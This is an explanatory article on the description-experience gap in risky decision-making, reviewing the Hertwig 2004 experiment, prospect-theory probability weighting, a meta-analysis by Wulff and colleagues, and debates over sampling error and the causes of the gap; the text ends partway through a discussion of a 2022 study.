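# The description-experience gap and how to ask people what they want

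## What is the description-experience gap?

The description-experience gap is a systematic difference that psychologists find between the choices people make from description and the choices they make from experience, even when the options are identical. People decide from description when they read the possible outcomes and their probabilities before choosing. They decide from experience when they observe outcomes one at a time before choosing, without being told the probabilities.

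A choice between two money prizes illustrates this. In a written description, option A pays $4 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, and option B pays $3 for sure. The reader knows every possible payoff and its probability before choosing.

Now suppose the same two options sit behind two unlabelled buttons on a screen. A person clicks the left button five times and sees 4, 4, 4, 0, 4. She clicks the right button twice and sees 3 both times. Nobody tells her that the left button shows a 4 on 80% of clicks, or that the right button always shows a 3. She clicks until she has an impression of each button and then picks one to play for money. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave this problem to 50 students in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who clicked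 the buttons.

Outside the laboratory, people learn about risks both from descriptions and from experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Parents who looked it up on an official American website read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know the same figures, but they also remember many vaccinated children, nearly all of whom were fine. If people who read about a rare harm give it more weight than people who have seen many cases without it, parents and doctors may disagree about the vaccine even when they agree on the facts.

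### Expected value, weights and rare events

The expected value of an option is its average payoff over many plays, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For the gamble above, that is 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $0 = $3.20, slightly more than the sure $3. A person is risk averse in a given choice if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or higher expected value, and risk seeking if she prefers a gamble to a sure amount that equals or exceeds the gamble's expected value. Most people who read about the $4 gamble turn it down, so they are risk averse in this choice.

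The standard explanation comes from *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). On this account, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. The weight is generally lower than the probability but tends to exceed it when the probability is small, so a small stated chance influences a choice more than it would in an expected-value calculation. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this may help explain why both lottery tickets and insurance appeal to people.

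Researchers can't observe these weights directly, so they infer them from people's choices. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, therefore insist on the words "as if". An as-if weight is the importance that a person's choices imply for an outcome, whatever she was thinking. Hertwig and Wulff also compare the weight with the outcome's true probability rather than with how often she saw it. Someone who clicks the left button five times, never sees the zero and takes the gamble has underweighted the zero in this sense, although she didn't know it was there.

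In this research, a rare event is an outcome with a probability of 20% or less, a threshold that Hertwig and colleagues admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. This is looser than the everyday meaning of "rare". In the $4 gamble, the rare event is getting nothing, which has a 20% chance.

Overweighting of small stated probabilities leads to the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured this pattern by having 25 graduate students each spend three hours choosing between described gambles and lists of sure amounts. From these choices, Tversky and Kahneman worked out the sure amount that each student treated as equal to each gamble. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, although its expected value is $5, and valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at only $78. The students' risk attitudes reversed for losses.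 A 5% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance seemed only as bad as a sure loss of $84. Across all the gambles of this kind, the students chose as follows.

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% risk seeking | 88% risk averse |
| Losses | 80% risk averse | 87% risk seeking |

The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. To summarise the weights, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve,

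w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight and γ controls how far the curve bends away from a straight line. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the value for gains, a 10% chance counts as if it were about 19%, and an 80% chance as if it were about 61%. Four dollars weighted at 61% come to roughly $2.43, which is less than $3, and so the curve accounts for the readers who refuse the $4 gamble. It fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Near zero, the two psychologists warned, people may greatly overweight a chance or neglect it altogether.

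All of this evidence concerns decisions from description. *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (Weber, Shafir and Blais, 2004) collected 226 data points from earlier human studies of choices between a sure thing and a gamble. In every one, the experimenters had described the options in numbers or pictures.

### Three laboratory procedures

Experiments on decisions from experience usually use the two buttons described above, which Hertwig and Wulff call a "computerized money machine". Each button stands for a set of outcomes with fixed probabilities, and each click draws one outcome at random. The experimenters then compare these choices with those of people who read a description of the same options. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) distinguishes three versions of the task,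 which differ in how a click affects the person's earnings and what the person learns from it.

In the sampling procedure, a person starts out knowing nothing about either button. She clicks them in any order, for as long as she likes, without winning or losing anything. When she feels ready, she stops and makes a single choice, and only this choice counts for money. Sampling takes only time and effort, so she has no financial reason to avoid a button that seems bad.

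In the partial-feedback procedure, the outcome of every click counts toward the person's payoff. A person chooses a button, sees what it paid but learns nothing about the other one, and chooses again, typically for many rounds. According to *Description- versus experience-based choice*, Barron and Erev's 2003 paper *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions* had 400 rounds. This procedure creates a tension between exploring and exploiting, because clicking a less familiar button means giving up a click on the one that has paid best so far. A person who has bad luck with a good button early on may leave it and never find out that it was good.

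The full-feedback procedure removes this tension. The person again chooses many times and every click counts, but after each click she also sees what the other button would have paid. She therefore learns equally about both buttons whichever she picks, without having to give anything up.

Wulff and colleagues report a gap under all three procedures. However, people make a single choice only in the sampling procedure, which matches how people usually choose from a description. An experiment that compares four hundred paid choices with one choice from a description varies both how people learn about the options and how often they choose.

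### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues separated these two differences with the sampling procedure, in which people sample freely and then choose once. Underweighting of rare events should disappear under this procedure if it came from choosing repeatedly, and remain if it came from learning by observation.

They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and used six problems from Barron and Erev's experiments, each a choice between two options with slightly different expected values. Half the students read the problems on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and clicked them to sample the options until they felt confident enough to choose. Each student answered three of the six problems, so each percentage in the results is based on 25 people. Everyone received $4.50 for taking part plus 2 cents per point won, so a 32-point prize was worth 64 cents. The students who sampled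 did so only briefly, with a median of 15 clicks per problem across both buttons.

Four of the problems set a gamble against a sure amount. The table gives the share of students who took the gamble.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Rare event | From description | From experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
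| 10% chance to lose 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance to lose 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

The gamble became more popular in two problems and less popular in the other two, so experience did not simply make people bolder or more cautious. The direction of each change depends on whether the rare event is good or bad. In the gamble on 32 points, the rare event is the win. If people give that win less weight after experience, the gamble becomes less attractive, and the share who took it fell from 48% to 20%. In the gamble on winning 4, the rare event is getting zero. The gamble becomes more attractive if people give the zero less weight, and the share who took it rose from 36% to 88%.

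The same reasoning applies to losses. A 10% chance of losing 32 is frightening only because of the size of the loss, so people who give that loss less weight are more likely to prefer the gamble to a sure loss of 3. Most readers accepted the sure loss, while most of those who had sampled gambled. In the gamble on losing 4, the rare event is losing nothing. Readers were drawn to that possibility, and 72% of them gambled, compared with 44% of those who had sampled.

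These changes run against the fourfold pattern in all four problems, although the majority choice reversed in only three. The exception was the 10% chance to win 32, which slightly fewer than half of readers took, although prospect theory would predict a majority. The other two problems offered a choice between two gambles. The share choosing a 20% chance to win 4 over a 25% chance to win 3 fell from 64% after description to 44% after experience. With the same alternative, the share choosing a 2.5% chance to win 32 fell from 64% to 12%. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the problem with the 20% chance to win 4.

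The results show clearly that rare events counted for less after experience than after description. They are weaker evidence that people in the experience group gave rare events less weight than their true probability. A person who weighted every outcome by its true probability would make the same choice as most of the experience group in all four problems in the table if each extra point mattered to her slightly less than the one before, to the degree that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. The experience group's choices are therefore consistent with either underweighting rare events or weighting them fairly accurately.

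### The other founding papers

Wulff and colleagues credit three papers with establishing the gap. In the earliest, by Barron and Erev, participants chose repeatedly with feedback. One problem offered an 80% chance of 4 or a sure 3. According to Hertwig and colleagues, people chose the gamble 63% of the time, whereas only 20% had chosen it from a description in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study. The students in Haifa, who sampled and then chose once, produced percentages close to Barron and Erev's across the six problems (a correlation of 0.93). That agreement is the main reason to think that repeated choice doesn't create the gap.

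Weber and colleagues came to the subject from research on animals. A foraging bee can learn the odds of finding nectar only by visiting flowers, and the researchers wanted to see how people choose under the same conditions. They gave 110 students at Ohio State University pairs of 50-card decks. In each pair, every card in one deck showed the same sum of money, while the other deck mixed zeros with a larger sum, and the two decks had the same expected value. The students turned over as many cards as they liked, about 20 on average, before choosing a deck to draw from for real money. A different group of students chose between the same options shown as pie charts.

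When people chose between a sure $1 and a 10% chance of $10, 60% of those shown pie charts gambled, compared with 32% of those who drew cards. When the choice was between a sure $9 and a 90% chance of $10, 28% of the pie-chart group gambled, compared with 76% of the card group. We would expect both differences if people give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience. But the groups also differed when no event was rare. Offered a sure $1 or an even chance of $2, 76% of the pie-chart group gambled, compared with 42% of the card group. The weight people give rare events explains much of the gap in these early experiments, but it cannot explain the difference in the even-chance gamble.

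### Choices and statements about preferences

An experiment of this kind is a form of preference elicitation, which means any procedure for finding out what a person wants. A researcher can ask for a stated preference, which is what a person says she wants in a survey, an instruction or a rule, such as "I would rather avoid risks with money". Or the researcher can look for a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices or ratings imply she wants. For example, her choice of the $4 gamble might suggest a taste for risk.

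The students in Haifa all revealed their preferences by choosing, whether they read the problems or clicked the buttons. None of them had to describe their attitude to risk. The description-experience gap is therefore a difference between two sets of revealed preferences, and it arises from how people learned about their options. Whether people can accurately say what they want is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

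## How large is the gap, and where does it appear?

The students in Haifa showed an average gap of 36 percentage points across six problems. Later experiments have found a smaller gap on average. Wulff and colleagues pooled the sampling-procedure experiments they could find up to the end of 2016 and put the gap at about 10 or 13 points, depending on how they scored it. The gap is about 20 points when one option is a sure amount, and much smaller when both options are gambles.

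### How the researchers chose the studies

Wulff and colleagues started from 304 articles that cited the 2004 experiment. They kept the 29 in which individuals chose between two options, knew nothing about the options at the start, drew the outcomes themselves and paid nothing to do so. They also checked 1,916 further search results and found no others that qualified.

The researchers then asked for the raw data to re-analyse individual choices instead of averaging published results. They obtained it for 25 of the articles and later added two articles from 2016 and an unpublished online replication of the 2004 experiment. The final pool held 80 data sets, with 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people.

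Two of the three founding papers are missing from this pool because Barron and Erev did not use the sampling procedure, and Weber and colleagues did not record which cards each student turned over.

To measure the gap, Wulff and colleagues used only the data sets that let them compare readers with people who had sampled for as long as they liked. They also excluded experiments designed to shrink the gap, leaving 35 data sets.

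### Two ways of scoring the gap

Experience makes some gambles more popular and others less popular, so the changes would partly cancel out in a plain average. Researchers therefore decide in advance which choice should become more common after experience. Wulff and colleagues used the two most common scoring methods.

The rare-event score is the percentage of samplers who made the choice we would expect from someone who gives the rare event little weight, minus the percentage of readers who did. When the gamble was an 80% chance to win 4, the expected choice was to gamble, and 88% of samplers and 36% of readers did so in 2004, a gap of 52 points. When the gamble was a 10% chance to win 32, the expected choice was the sure 3, which 80% of samplers and 52% of readers took, a gap of 28 points. A negative score would mean that the rare event counted for more after experience than after description.

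The prospect-theory score is how often people make the choice predicted by the curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. Those curves overweight small probabilities, so they should predict readers' choices better than samplers'. For example, they predict that people will prefer a sure 3 to an 80% chance of 4. In 2004, 64% of readers and 12% of samplers chose the sure 3, again a gap of 52 points.

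The two methods can also score the same choice differently. Suppose the choice is between a sure 3 points and a 10% chance to win 10. A person who gives the prize too little weight takes the 3. A person who follows the 1992 curve also takes the 3, because 10 points weighted at 19% come to only 1.9. Taking the 3 counts toward the gap on the rare-event score and against it on the prospect-theory score. The two methods' predictions matched for 67% of the decisions from experience.

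### The average gap and publication bias

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on the rare-event score and 13.4 points on the prospect-theory score, and both were statistically significant. The gap was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets on the rare-event score and in 29 of 35 on the prospect-theory score. The rare-event score could not be used for two data sets because their options had many outcomes.

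Wulff and colleagues also express the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of making the choice that counts toward the gap were 1.43 times as high after experience as after description on the rare-event score, and 1.77 times as high on the prospect-theory score. If half of the people who read descriptions made that choice, about 59% of those who sampled would make it on the first score and about 64% on the second.

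An average of this kind will be too high if journals reject studies that find no gap. A funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision, can help detect this problem. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a lopsided scatter suggests that some results are missing. Wulff and colleagues found that the scatter was slightly lopsided with both scores. They then used a standard method to fill in the results that seemed to be missing, and report that this did not affect their findings. They also had the impression that researchers had disputed the gap from early on, which gave journals reason to publish evidence on either side.

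### Safe options and rarer events

The size of the gap depended most on whether one of the options was safe, and also on how rare the rarest outcome was. The table shows the gap in percentage points on each score.

| Choice | Score | Rarest outcome under 15% | Rarest outcome over 15% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against risky | Rare-event | 23.5 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| Safe against risky | Prospect-theory | 23.5 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
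| Risky against risky | Rare-event | 6.7 | −2.7 | 2.1 |
| Risky against risky | Prospect-theory | 12.4 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

In a later summary of the same meta-analysis, Hertwig and Wulff give slightly different figures for this contrast, 18.7 points with a safe option and 7 points without one. They also report an average gap of 13.3 points when the rare event has a probability of 5% or less.

In Wulff and colleagues' breakdown, the gap between two risky options shrinks by about 10 points when the rarest outcome has a probability above 15%. This doesn't quite fit their statement that rarity increased the gap only when one option was safe.

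Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap on either score. This counts against the idea that the gap arises because people are careless when nothing is at stake. The gap was somewhat smaller for problems later in a session, although only a few studies recorded the order. Problems involving losses produced a larger gap on the prospect-theory score but not on the rare-event score.

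The same contrast appears in experiments where every click affects the payoff. In a smaller survey of such experiments with partial feedback, Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 21.4 points on the rare-event score, more than twice the figure for the sampling procedure. But 86% of the choices in those experiments involved a safe option, compared with 28% in the sampling experiments. Among choices between a safe option and a gamble with a rarer outcome, the gap exceeded 20 points under both procedures.

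### What the contrast means for other choices

Most studies of the gap have included choices between a safe option and a risky one, which economists and psychologists also often use to measure a person's attitude to risk. Four of the six problems in the 2004 experiment had this form, as did every problem that Weber and colleagues gave their students, so much of the evidence for a large gap comes from one type of decision. Deciding whether to pay a fixed premium for insurance is similar. We should not expect a 20-point gap when people choose between two medicines that each have their own rare side effects, because both options are risky.

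People may treat described and experienced gambles differently even though the average gap for two risky options is small. When both options contain an unlikely outcome, giving less weight to both can leave the comparison between them almost unchanged. For example, a 20% chance to win 4 and a 25% chance to win 3 both lose some of their appeal. In many such problems, as in the choice between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 10, people would pick the same option whether they overweight or underweight the rare event, so their choices cannot reveal a gap. Wulff and colleagues calculate that this was true of 40% of the choices between two risky options in their pool, but only 13% of the choices with a safe option.

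The evidence on choices between two risky options is also narrow, since two research projects from 2016 supplied 56% of them. The two such problems in the 2004 experiment showed gaps of 20 and 52 points, so a large gap is possible even if it is not typical. Wulff and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether the gap is confined to choices with a safe option.

### A gap without rare events

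Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, tested whether the gap requires a rare event. They had University of Alberta students choose between a safe option and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. People who read about such options tend to avoid the gamble for gains and accept it for losses. Psychologists call this the reflection effect, and it is consistent with the fourfold pattern.

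In the first experiment, 56 students chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 points or nothing with equal probability. Two more doors worked the same way but took points away. After each choice, the students saw what they had won or lost. In separate rounds, they chose between written versions of these options, with a pie chart for the gamble and no feedback.

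The students showed the usual reflection effect when they chose from description, gambling more often for losses than for gains. The effect reversed when they chose from experience. Bad luck in the draws can't easily explain this reversal, because the risky doors produced their better outcome 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses.

Ludvig and Spetch considered whether winning and losing points had put the students in a more emotional state during the rounds with doors. In a second experiment, 27 other students first learned what the doors did and then made all their choices without feedback, with described and experienced options in the same rounds. These students also gambled more for gains and less for losses after experience than after description, although the ordinary reflection effect for described options was no longer statistically significant.

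These experiments show that a gap can arise without rare events, but its direction is uncertain. In Weber and colleagues' even-chance gamble, experience made students less willing to gamble for a gain, whereas Ludvig and Spetch found the opposite. The studies differ in several ways that might matter. For example, Weber's students chose once for real money, while Ludvig and Spetch's students made dozens of choices for points.

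### Comparing a described option with an experienced one

In nearly all of this research, people either read about both options or sample both. Outside the laboratory, someone may have to compare a medicine she has taken for years with one she has only read about. If people evaluate each option separately, she is likely to give more weight to a 10% chance of a side effect from the new medicine than to the same chance from the old one.

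Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) tested this prediction in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* In their first experiment, 219 students at the University of Konstanz each made 112 choices between two money lotteries. One group read about both lotteries, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other. In a second experiment, they repeated the test online with a more varied group.

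The researchers fitted prospect theory's curves to the choices, using the outcomes each person had seen. The curves differed clearly between the group that read about both options and the group that sampled both, which adds recent evidence for the basic gap. In the mixed group, however, the curves for the described and experienced options did not differ. People also did not generally favour either kind of option, though they tended to draw more samples from an experienced option when the alternative was described.

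Tiede and colleagues infer that people facing a mixed choice convert both options into a common form before comparing them. If so, a gap between two groups, such as the parents and doctors in the vaccine example, need not appear within one person who weighs a description against her own experience. But the analysis starts from what each person saw, so it cannot rule out the simpler difference that arises when someone never saw a rare outcome in the option she sampled.

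### Loss aversion

Loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more heavily than an equal gain, may also differ between description and experience. Researchers measure it with mixed gambles, in which a person can win or lose, but few studies of the description-experience gap have included any.

In a conference poster, *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, Busch and Pachur (2024) re-analysed six data sets. Most showed loss aversion after both description and experience. The difference between the two was small (0.14 standard deviations), and they concluded that the available data did not establish that it was real.

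Busch and Pachur are more confident in their later reports. In a 2025 conference abstract with the same title, they describe a re-analysis with more than 430 people in each condition, which matches the size of the six data sets on the poster. They now say the re-analysis suggests stronger loss aversion after experience than after description. In another conference abstract, *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?* (2026), they call the differences substantial and add that a new large study confirms them.

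Neither abstract gives the size of the difference or explains why the conclusion changed. The change could come from a different statistical model, since the poster combined separate estimates from each data set and the 2026 abstract mentions a multi-level model. The new study is the more important evidence because its purpose was to make up for the small samples and the shortage of mixed gambles in the earlier data. Until its full results are available, a gap in loss aversion is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gap for rare events.

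### Beyond money gambles

Researchers have also reported differences between description and experience in choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, in strategic games, in consumer and investment decisions, and in medical judgements. Hertwig and Wulff list further examples from research on how people categorize things, how confident they are in their estimates and how they search for objects in a picture. They caution that over- and underweighting of rare events may not explain all of these differences.

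The gap also appears in causal reasoning, though in a different form. If a car won't start and its battery is found to be dead, an empty fuel tank becomes a less likely explanation, because the dead battery already accounts for the problem. People often fail to make this adjustment. Wulff and colleagues cite experiments by Rehder and Waldmann in which some people read a description of how causes and effects were related, while others saw data that reflected the same relations. Those who read the description departed further from correct reasoning. Because these experiments tested how people infer one cause from another, they show a description-experience gap in a broader sense than the one measured with gambles.

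## What causes the gap?

Small samples are the largest known cause of the gap. People who learn by clicking usually stop early, so many of them see a rare outcome too few times or not at all. But a gap remains even when experimenters make sure people's samples are accurate, and researchers disagree about why.

### Small samples

Wulff and colleagues re-analysed 40,246 decisions by people who could sample for as long as they liked. The median number of draws across both options was 20, and 14 when one option was safe. In 36% of all decisions, at least one possible outcome never came up in the person's draws.

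Suppose a person is choosing between a sure 3 and a 10% chance to win 32, and she makes 14 draws first, seven from each button. Each draw from the gamble has a 90% chance of showing a zero, so she has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of seeing only zeros. Nearly half of the people who sample this way would therefore think they were choosing between 3 and nothing, and would take the 3 whatever their attitude to risk.

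The other 52% would see the 32 at least once in seven draws, or at least 14% of the time, which is more than its true probability of 10%. Small samples therefore make a rare event seem too rare to many people and too common to others, but averaged over everyone, the 32 would still appear on 10% of draws.

The number of times an outcome appears in a fixed number of independent draws follows a binomial distribution. For a rare outcome, this distribution is lopsided, because the count can't fall below zero but can rise well above its average. Its skewness, which measures how lopsided it is, equals

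(1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the outcome and N is the number of draws. The skewness is zero for an even chance and positive for anything less likely. It grows as the outcome becomes rarer or the sample smaller. For an outcome with a probability of 10%, it is about 1.0 with 7 draws and 0.27 with 100.

Wulff and colleagues conclude that most people will see a rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. This tendency does not hold for every sample size. With six draws, 53% of people would never see a 10% outcome. With seven, only 48% would miss it, and the rest would see it in at least one draw out of seven, which is more than 10%. In the pooled data, the median observed frequency was below the true probability for rare outcomes and above it for common ones.

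### Why people stop early

In *Decisions from Experience: Why Small Samples?*, Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) offered one reason people are content with so few draws. They showed mathematically that small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes choosing easier. They called this the amplification effect.

In the example, the true averages are 3.2 for the gamble and 3 for the sure amount, which are hard to tell apart. A person who draws seven zeros compares an average of 0 with 3. One who draws a single 32 and six zeros compares an average of about 4.6 with 3. The two people would probably choose differently, but both would find the choice easier than someone who knew the true averages.

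Wulff and colleagues found the same effect in their data. The median difference between the two averages, as a share of the larger one, was about 40% in the samples people drew, compared with 19% in the described problems.

The size of the payoffs and competition also affect how much people sample. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, people drew 33 times instead of 11 when the payoffs were ten times larger. In another, people drew about 18 times when alone and once when they had to compete with someone else.

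Someone who has sampled the options can choose without thinking about probabilities, by adding up what each button paid, dividing by the number of draws and picking the button with the higher average. Hertwig and Pleskac call this the natural-mean heuristic. When people had seen every possible outcome, a median of 66% of their choices favoured the option with the higher average in their sample. When they had missed an outcome, the median was 89%. People who read descriptions of the options chose the one with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. If people who sample only compare averages, they aren't overweighting or underweighting probabilities, and sampling error alone would produce the gap.

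The 2004 results suggest this isn't the full explanation. If everyone drew seven times from the gamble on 32 and then picked the higher average, about 52% would gamble. Only 20% of the students in Haifa gambled. Not all of them drew seven times, and only 25 faced this problem, but the difference is large. Some students probably saw the 32 and turned the gamble down anyway.

### Recency and the freedom to stop

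These students may have given more weight to their latest draws than to earlier ones, which psychologists call a recency effect. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so the effect would reduce its influence even on people who had seen it.

The published results on recency are mixed. Of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 10 found that later draws counted more, 9 found that order made no difference, and 2 found that early draws counted more. The results seemed to depend on who decided when to stop drawing. Recency appeared in 7 of the 9 studies in which people sampled freely, but in only 3 of the 8 in which the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

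Wulff and colleagues then tested this pattern on the raw data. They divided each person's draws into an earlier and a later part and worked out which option had the higher average in each. When people had sampled freely, the later part predicted their choices better than the earlier part by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers divided the draws. When the experimenter had fixed the number of draws, the two parts predicted choices equally well.

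Forgetting can't easily explain this difference. Experiments with a fixed number of draws usually required longer samples, so people should have forgotten more of their early draws and shown more recency.

A better explanation may be optional stopping, where people stop sampling because of what they have just seen. Suppose someone keeps clicking on the gamble until a 32 appears, then stops and chooses the gamble. Her last draw will match her choice even if she gave every draw the same weight, because she stopped when she saw it. Wulff and colleagues show that such stopping rules can produce a recency effect, but add that these rules cannot by themselves make people underweight rare events. If this explanation is right, recency may be largely a by-product of how people search and not an important cause of the gap.

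Another possibility is that people re-evaluate the options after every draw if they must decide when to stop, which gives recent draws more influence. Wulff and colleagues could not rule this out.

### Is sampling error the whole cause?

If sampling error were the only cause, the gap would disappear once people's samples matched the descriptions. Researchers have tried several ways of matching them, and the table shows the gaps that remained in the studies Wulff and colleagues collected.

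| Method | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raising the payoffs so that people sample more | 13 |
| Requiring large samples, such as 100 draws | 14.8, 14.8, 19.8 |
| Requiring large samples that match the true probabilities exactly | 18.7, 22.7 |
| Using an algorithm to keep samples close to the true probabilities | 4.1, 26.1 |
| Describing to readers the frequencies that samplers saw | 4.8, 10 |
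| Counting only the trials in which samples matched the description | 3.5 |

The weighted average gap was 14.8 points. This is higher than the average for all sampling experiments, but the two figures cover different mixes of problems. In experiments with a fixed number of draws, 84% of the choices were between a safe option and a risky one, and the gap in such choices is normally about 20 points. Wulff and colleagues conclude that reducing sampling error shrinks the gap but does not eliminate it.

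The results vary widely, partly because each method also changes something else. Requiring 100 draws means people can't stop when they want to. Yoking, in which each reader gets a description of what one sampler saw, can produce trivial problems. If a sampler never saw the 32, her matched reader has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3. Both will take the 3, so their agreement isn't evidence about how people treat rare events.

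The largest and smallest gaps in the table come from the same experiment, by Camilleri and Newell. The gap was 26.1 points with their algorithm but 3.5 points when they counted only the trials in which experience matched the description. Sampling error seems to explain nearly all of the gap in that experiment.

Wulff and colleagues applied the same idea to their much larger pool. They selected trials in which the frequency a person saw was within a tenth of the true probability, so 9% or 11% would count as a match for 10%. In these 3,681 trials, about 9% of the total, the gap remained under both scoring methods. It also appeared in five of the six problems with at least 40 matching trials.

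This is good evidence that sampling error isn't the only cause. It avoids the side effects of the other methods because most of these people sampled freely and happened to see accurate frequencies. But they may not be typical, because to see a 10% outcome between 9% and 11% of the time, they had to draw from that option at least ten times, which is more than most people do. They also didn't know that their samples were accurate.

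### The dispute over probability weighting

The remaining gap could mean that people weight probabilities differently after experience. Researchers test this by fitting prospect theory's weighting curves to choices, using the frequencies each person saw instead of the true probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula and similar ones, a value of the parameter γ below 1 generally means people overweight rare events, while a value above 1 means they underweight them.

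People can underweight a rare event relative to its true probability and still overweight it relative to how often it appeared in their sample.

In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) re-analysed two earlier data sets and ran three new experiments. They report that when they controlled for sampling error, people overweighted small probabilities more after experience than after description, the reverse of the usual gap.

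Their main explanation is regression to the mean. People who learn from experience have to estimate frequencies that a description would state. Their errors tend to pull extreme estimates toward the middle, so someone who has seen an outcome on 5% of draws might remember it as 10% and then give it too much weight.

Glöckner and colleagues also point out that only people who read the description know that the 3 is certain. Someone who has seen a 3 on every draw can't be sure that the next draw will be the same, so the safe option may lose some of its appeal.

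Other studies disagree about the weighting curves. Wulff and colleagues counted 32 published analyses of decisions from experience. Twelve found underweighting of rare events, 14 found overweighting, and three found weaker overweighting than in decisions from description. One found nearly accurate weighting, and two were inconclusive.

The same data can lead to different conclusions. Glöckner and colleagues re-analysed the results of a 2010 study and estimated γ at 0.91 after experience and 0.59 after description, which implies weaker overweighting after experience. They did not find this pattern in the other four data sets they analysed. Another team fitted the 2010 data with a model of both sampling and choice and estimated γ at 1.41 after experience, which implies underweighting.

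The type of choice may explain some of the disagreement. When Wulff and colleagues fitted curves to their pooled data, people who had sampled a safe option and a gamble seemed to give frequencies roughly the right weight. People who had sampled two risky options seemed to overweight rare events, as people do when they read descriptions of the options. Glöckner and colleagues supplied many of the choices between two risky options in that pool, so their finding could be correct for those choices but not for those where the ordinary gap is largest. However, Wulff and colleagues advise caution about these fits because most of the data sets had too few varied problems to estimate the curves reliably.

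### When people can learn the exact probabilities

Readers know the probabilities, while samplers have to infer them. Economists call a choice with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and people often avoid ambiguous options, so a gap could come from this uncertainty instead of from experience itself.

In *Experience and rationality under risk*, Aydogan and Gao (2020) removed the uncertainty about probabilities. They gave students at Erasmus University pairs of virtual urns, one risky and one safe, with 20 balls in each. One group read what the urns contained. The other group drew every ball from both urns, one at a time and without putting any back, so a student who kept track of the balls knew the exact probabilities.

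Aydogan and Gao also separated how people weight probabilities from how they value money. They first used each student's choices to estimate how much she valued different sums. They then had her choose between each gamble and the sure amount that she would find equally good if she weighted probabilities accurately. Choosing the gamble showed that she overweighted the chance of the larger prize, and choosing the sure amount showed that she underweighted it.

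The students who had read about the urns overweighted the 5% and 10% chances of the larger prize. Those who had drawn the balls did not clearly overweight or underweight either chance, but they did underweight a 20% chance. Overall, experience weakened the usual overweighting of rare outcomes without reversing it, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

This contradicts the idea that experience makes people systematically underweight what they have seen. It also contradicts Glöckner and colleagues' finding that experience makes people overweight rare events more than descriptions do. But the experiment was small, with 45 readers and 43 samplers who each made seven of these choices. When Aydogan and Gao fitted full weighting curves to the two groups, the difference between the curves was too uncertain to establish a gap. The experiment also didn't test what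 people do when they sample freely, because every sampler had to draw all the balls.

Aydogan and Gao point out another way free sampling can mislead researchers. Suppose a rare prize has a probability of 10% and everyone draws five times. Half of the people never see the prize, and the other half see it once, or 20% of the time, so the average frequency is exactly 10%. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, 0% gets a weight of 0 and 20% gets a weight of about 26%, for an average of about 13%. People who read that the probability is 10% give it a weight of about 19%. The people who draw and the people who read would appear to weight probabilities differently even though everyone used the same curve.

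### Separating experience from inference

Aydogan and Gao let people learn the probabilities exactly, but outside the laboratory people usually have only a sample. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, asked how much of the gap comes from drawing conclusions from a sample and how much from collecting it oneself.

The experiment compared three groups. The first drew their own samples, the second saw the complete record of someone else's draws, and the third read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. For example, if a person in the first group drew one 32 and nine zeros, someone in the second saw those ten results, and someone in the third read that the chance of winning 32 was 10%. All three groups knew which outcomes were possible, and the first group could see its past draws on the screen.

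The second and third groups saw the same frequency but did not have the same information. A person who knows that the chance is exactly 10% can be certain that the gamble has a higher expected value than the sure 3, but a person who has seen one win in ten draws can't, because the true chance may be lower.

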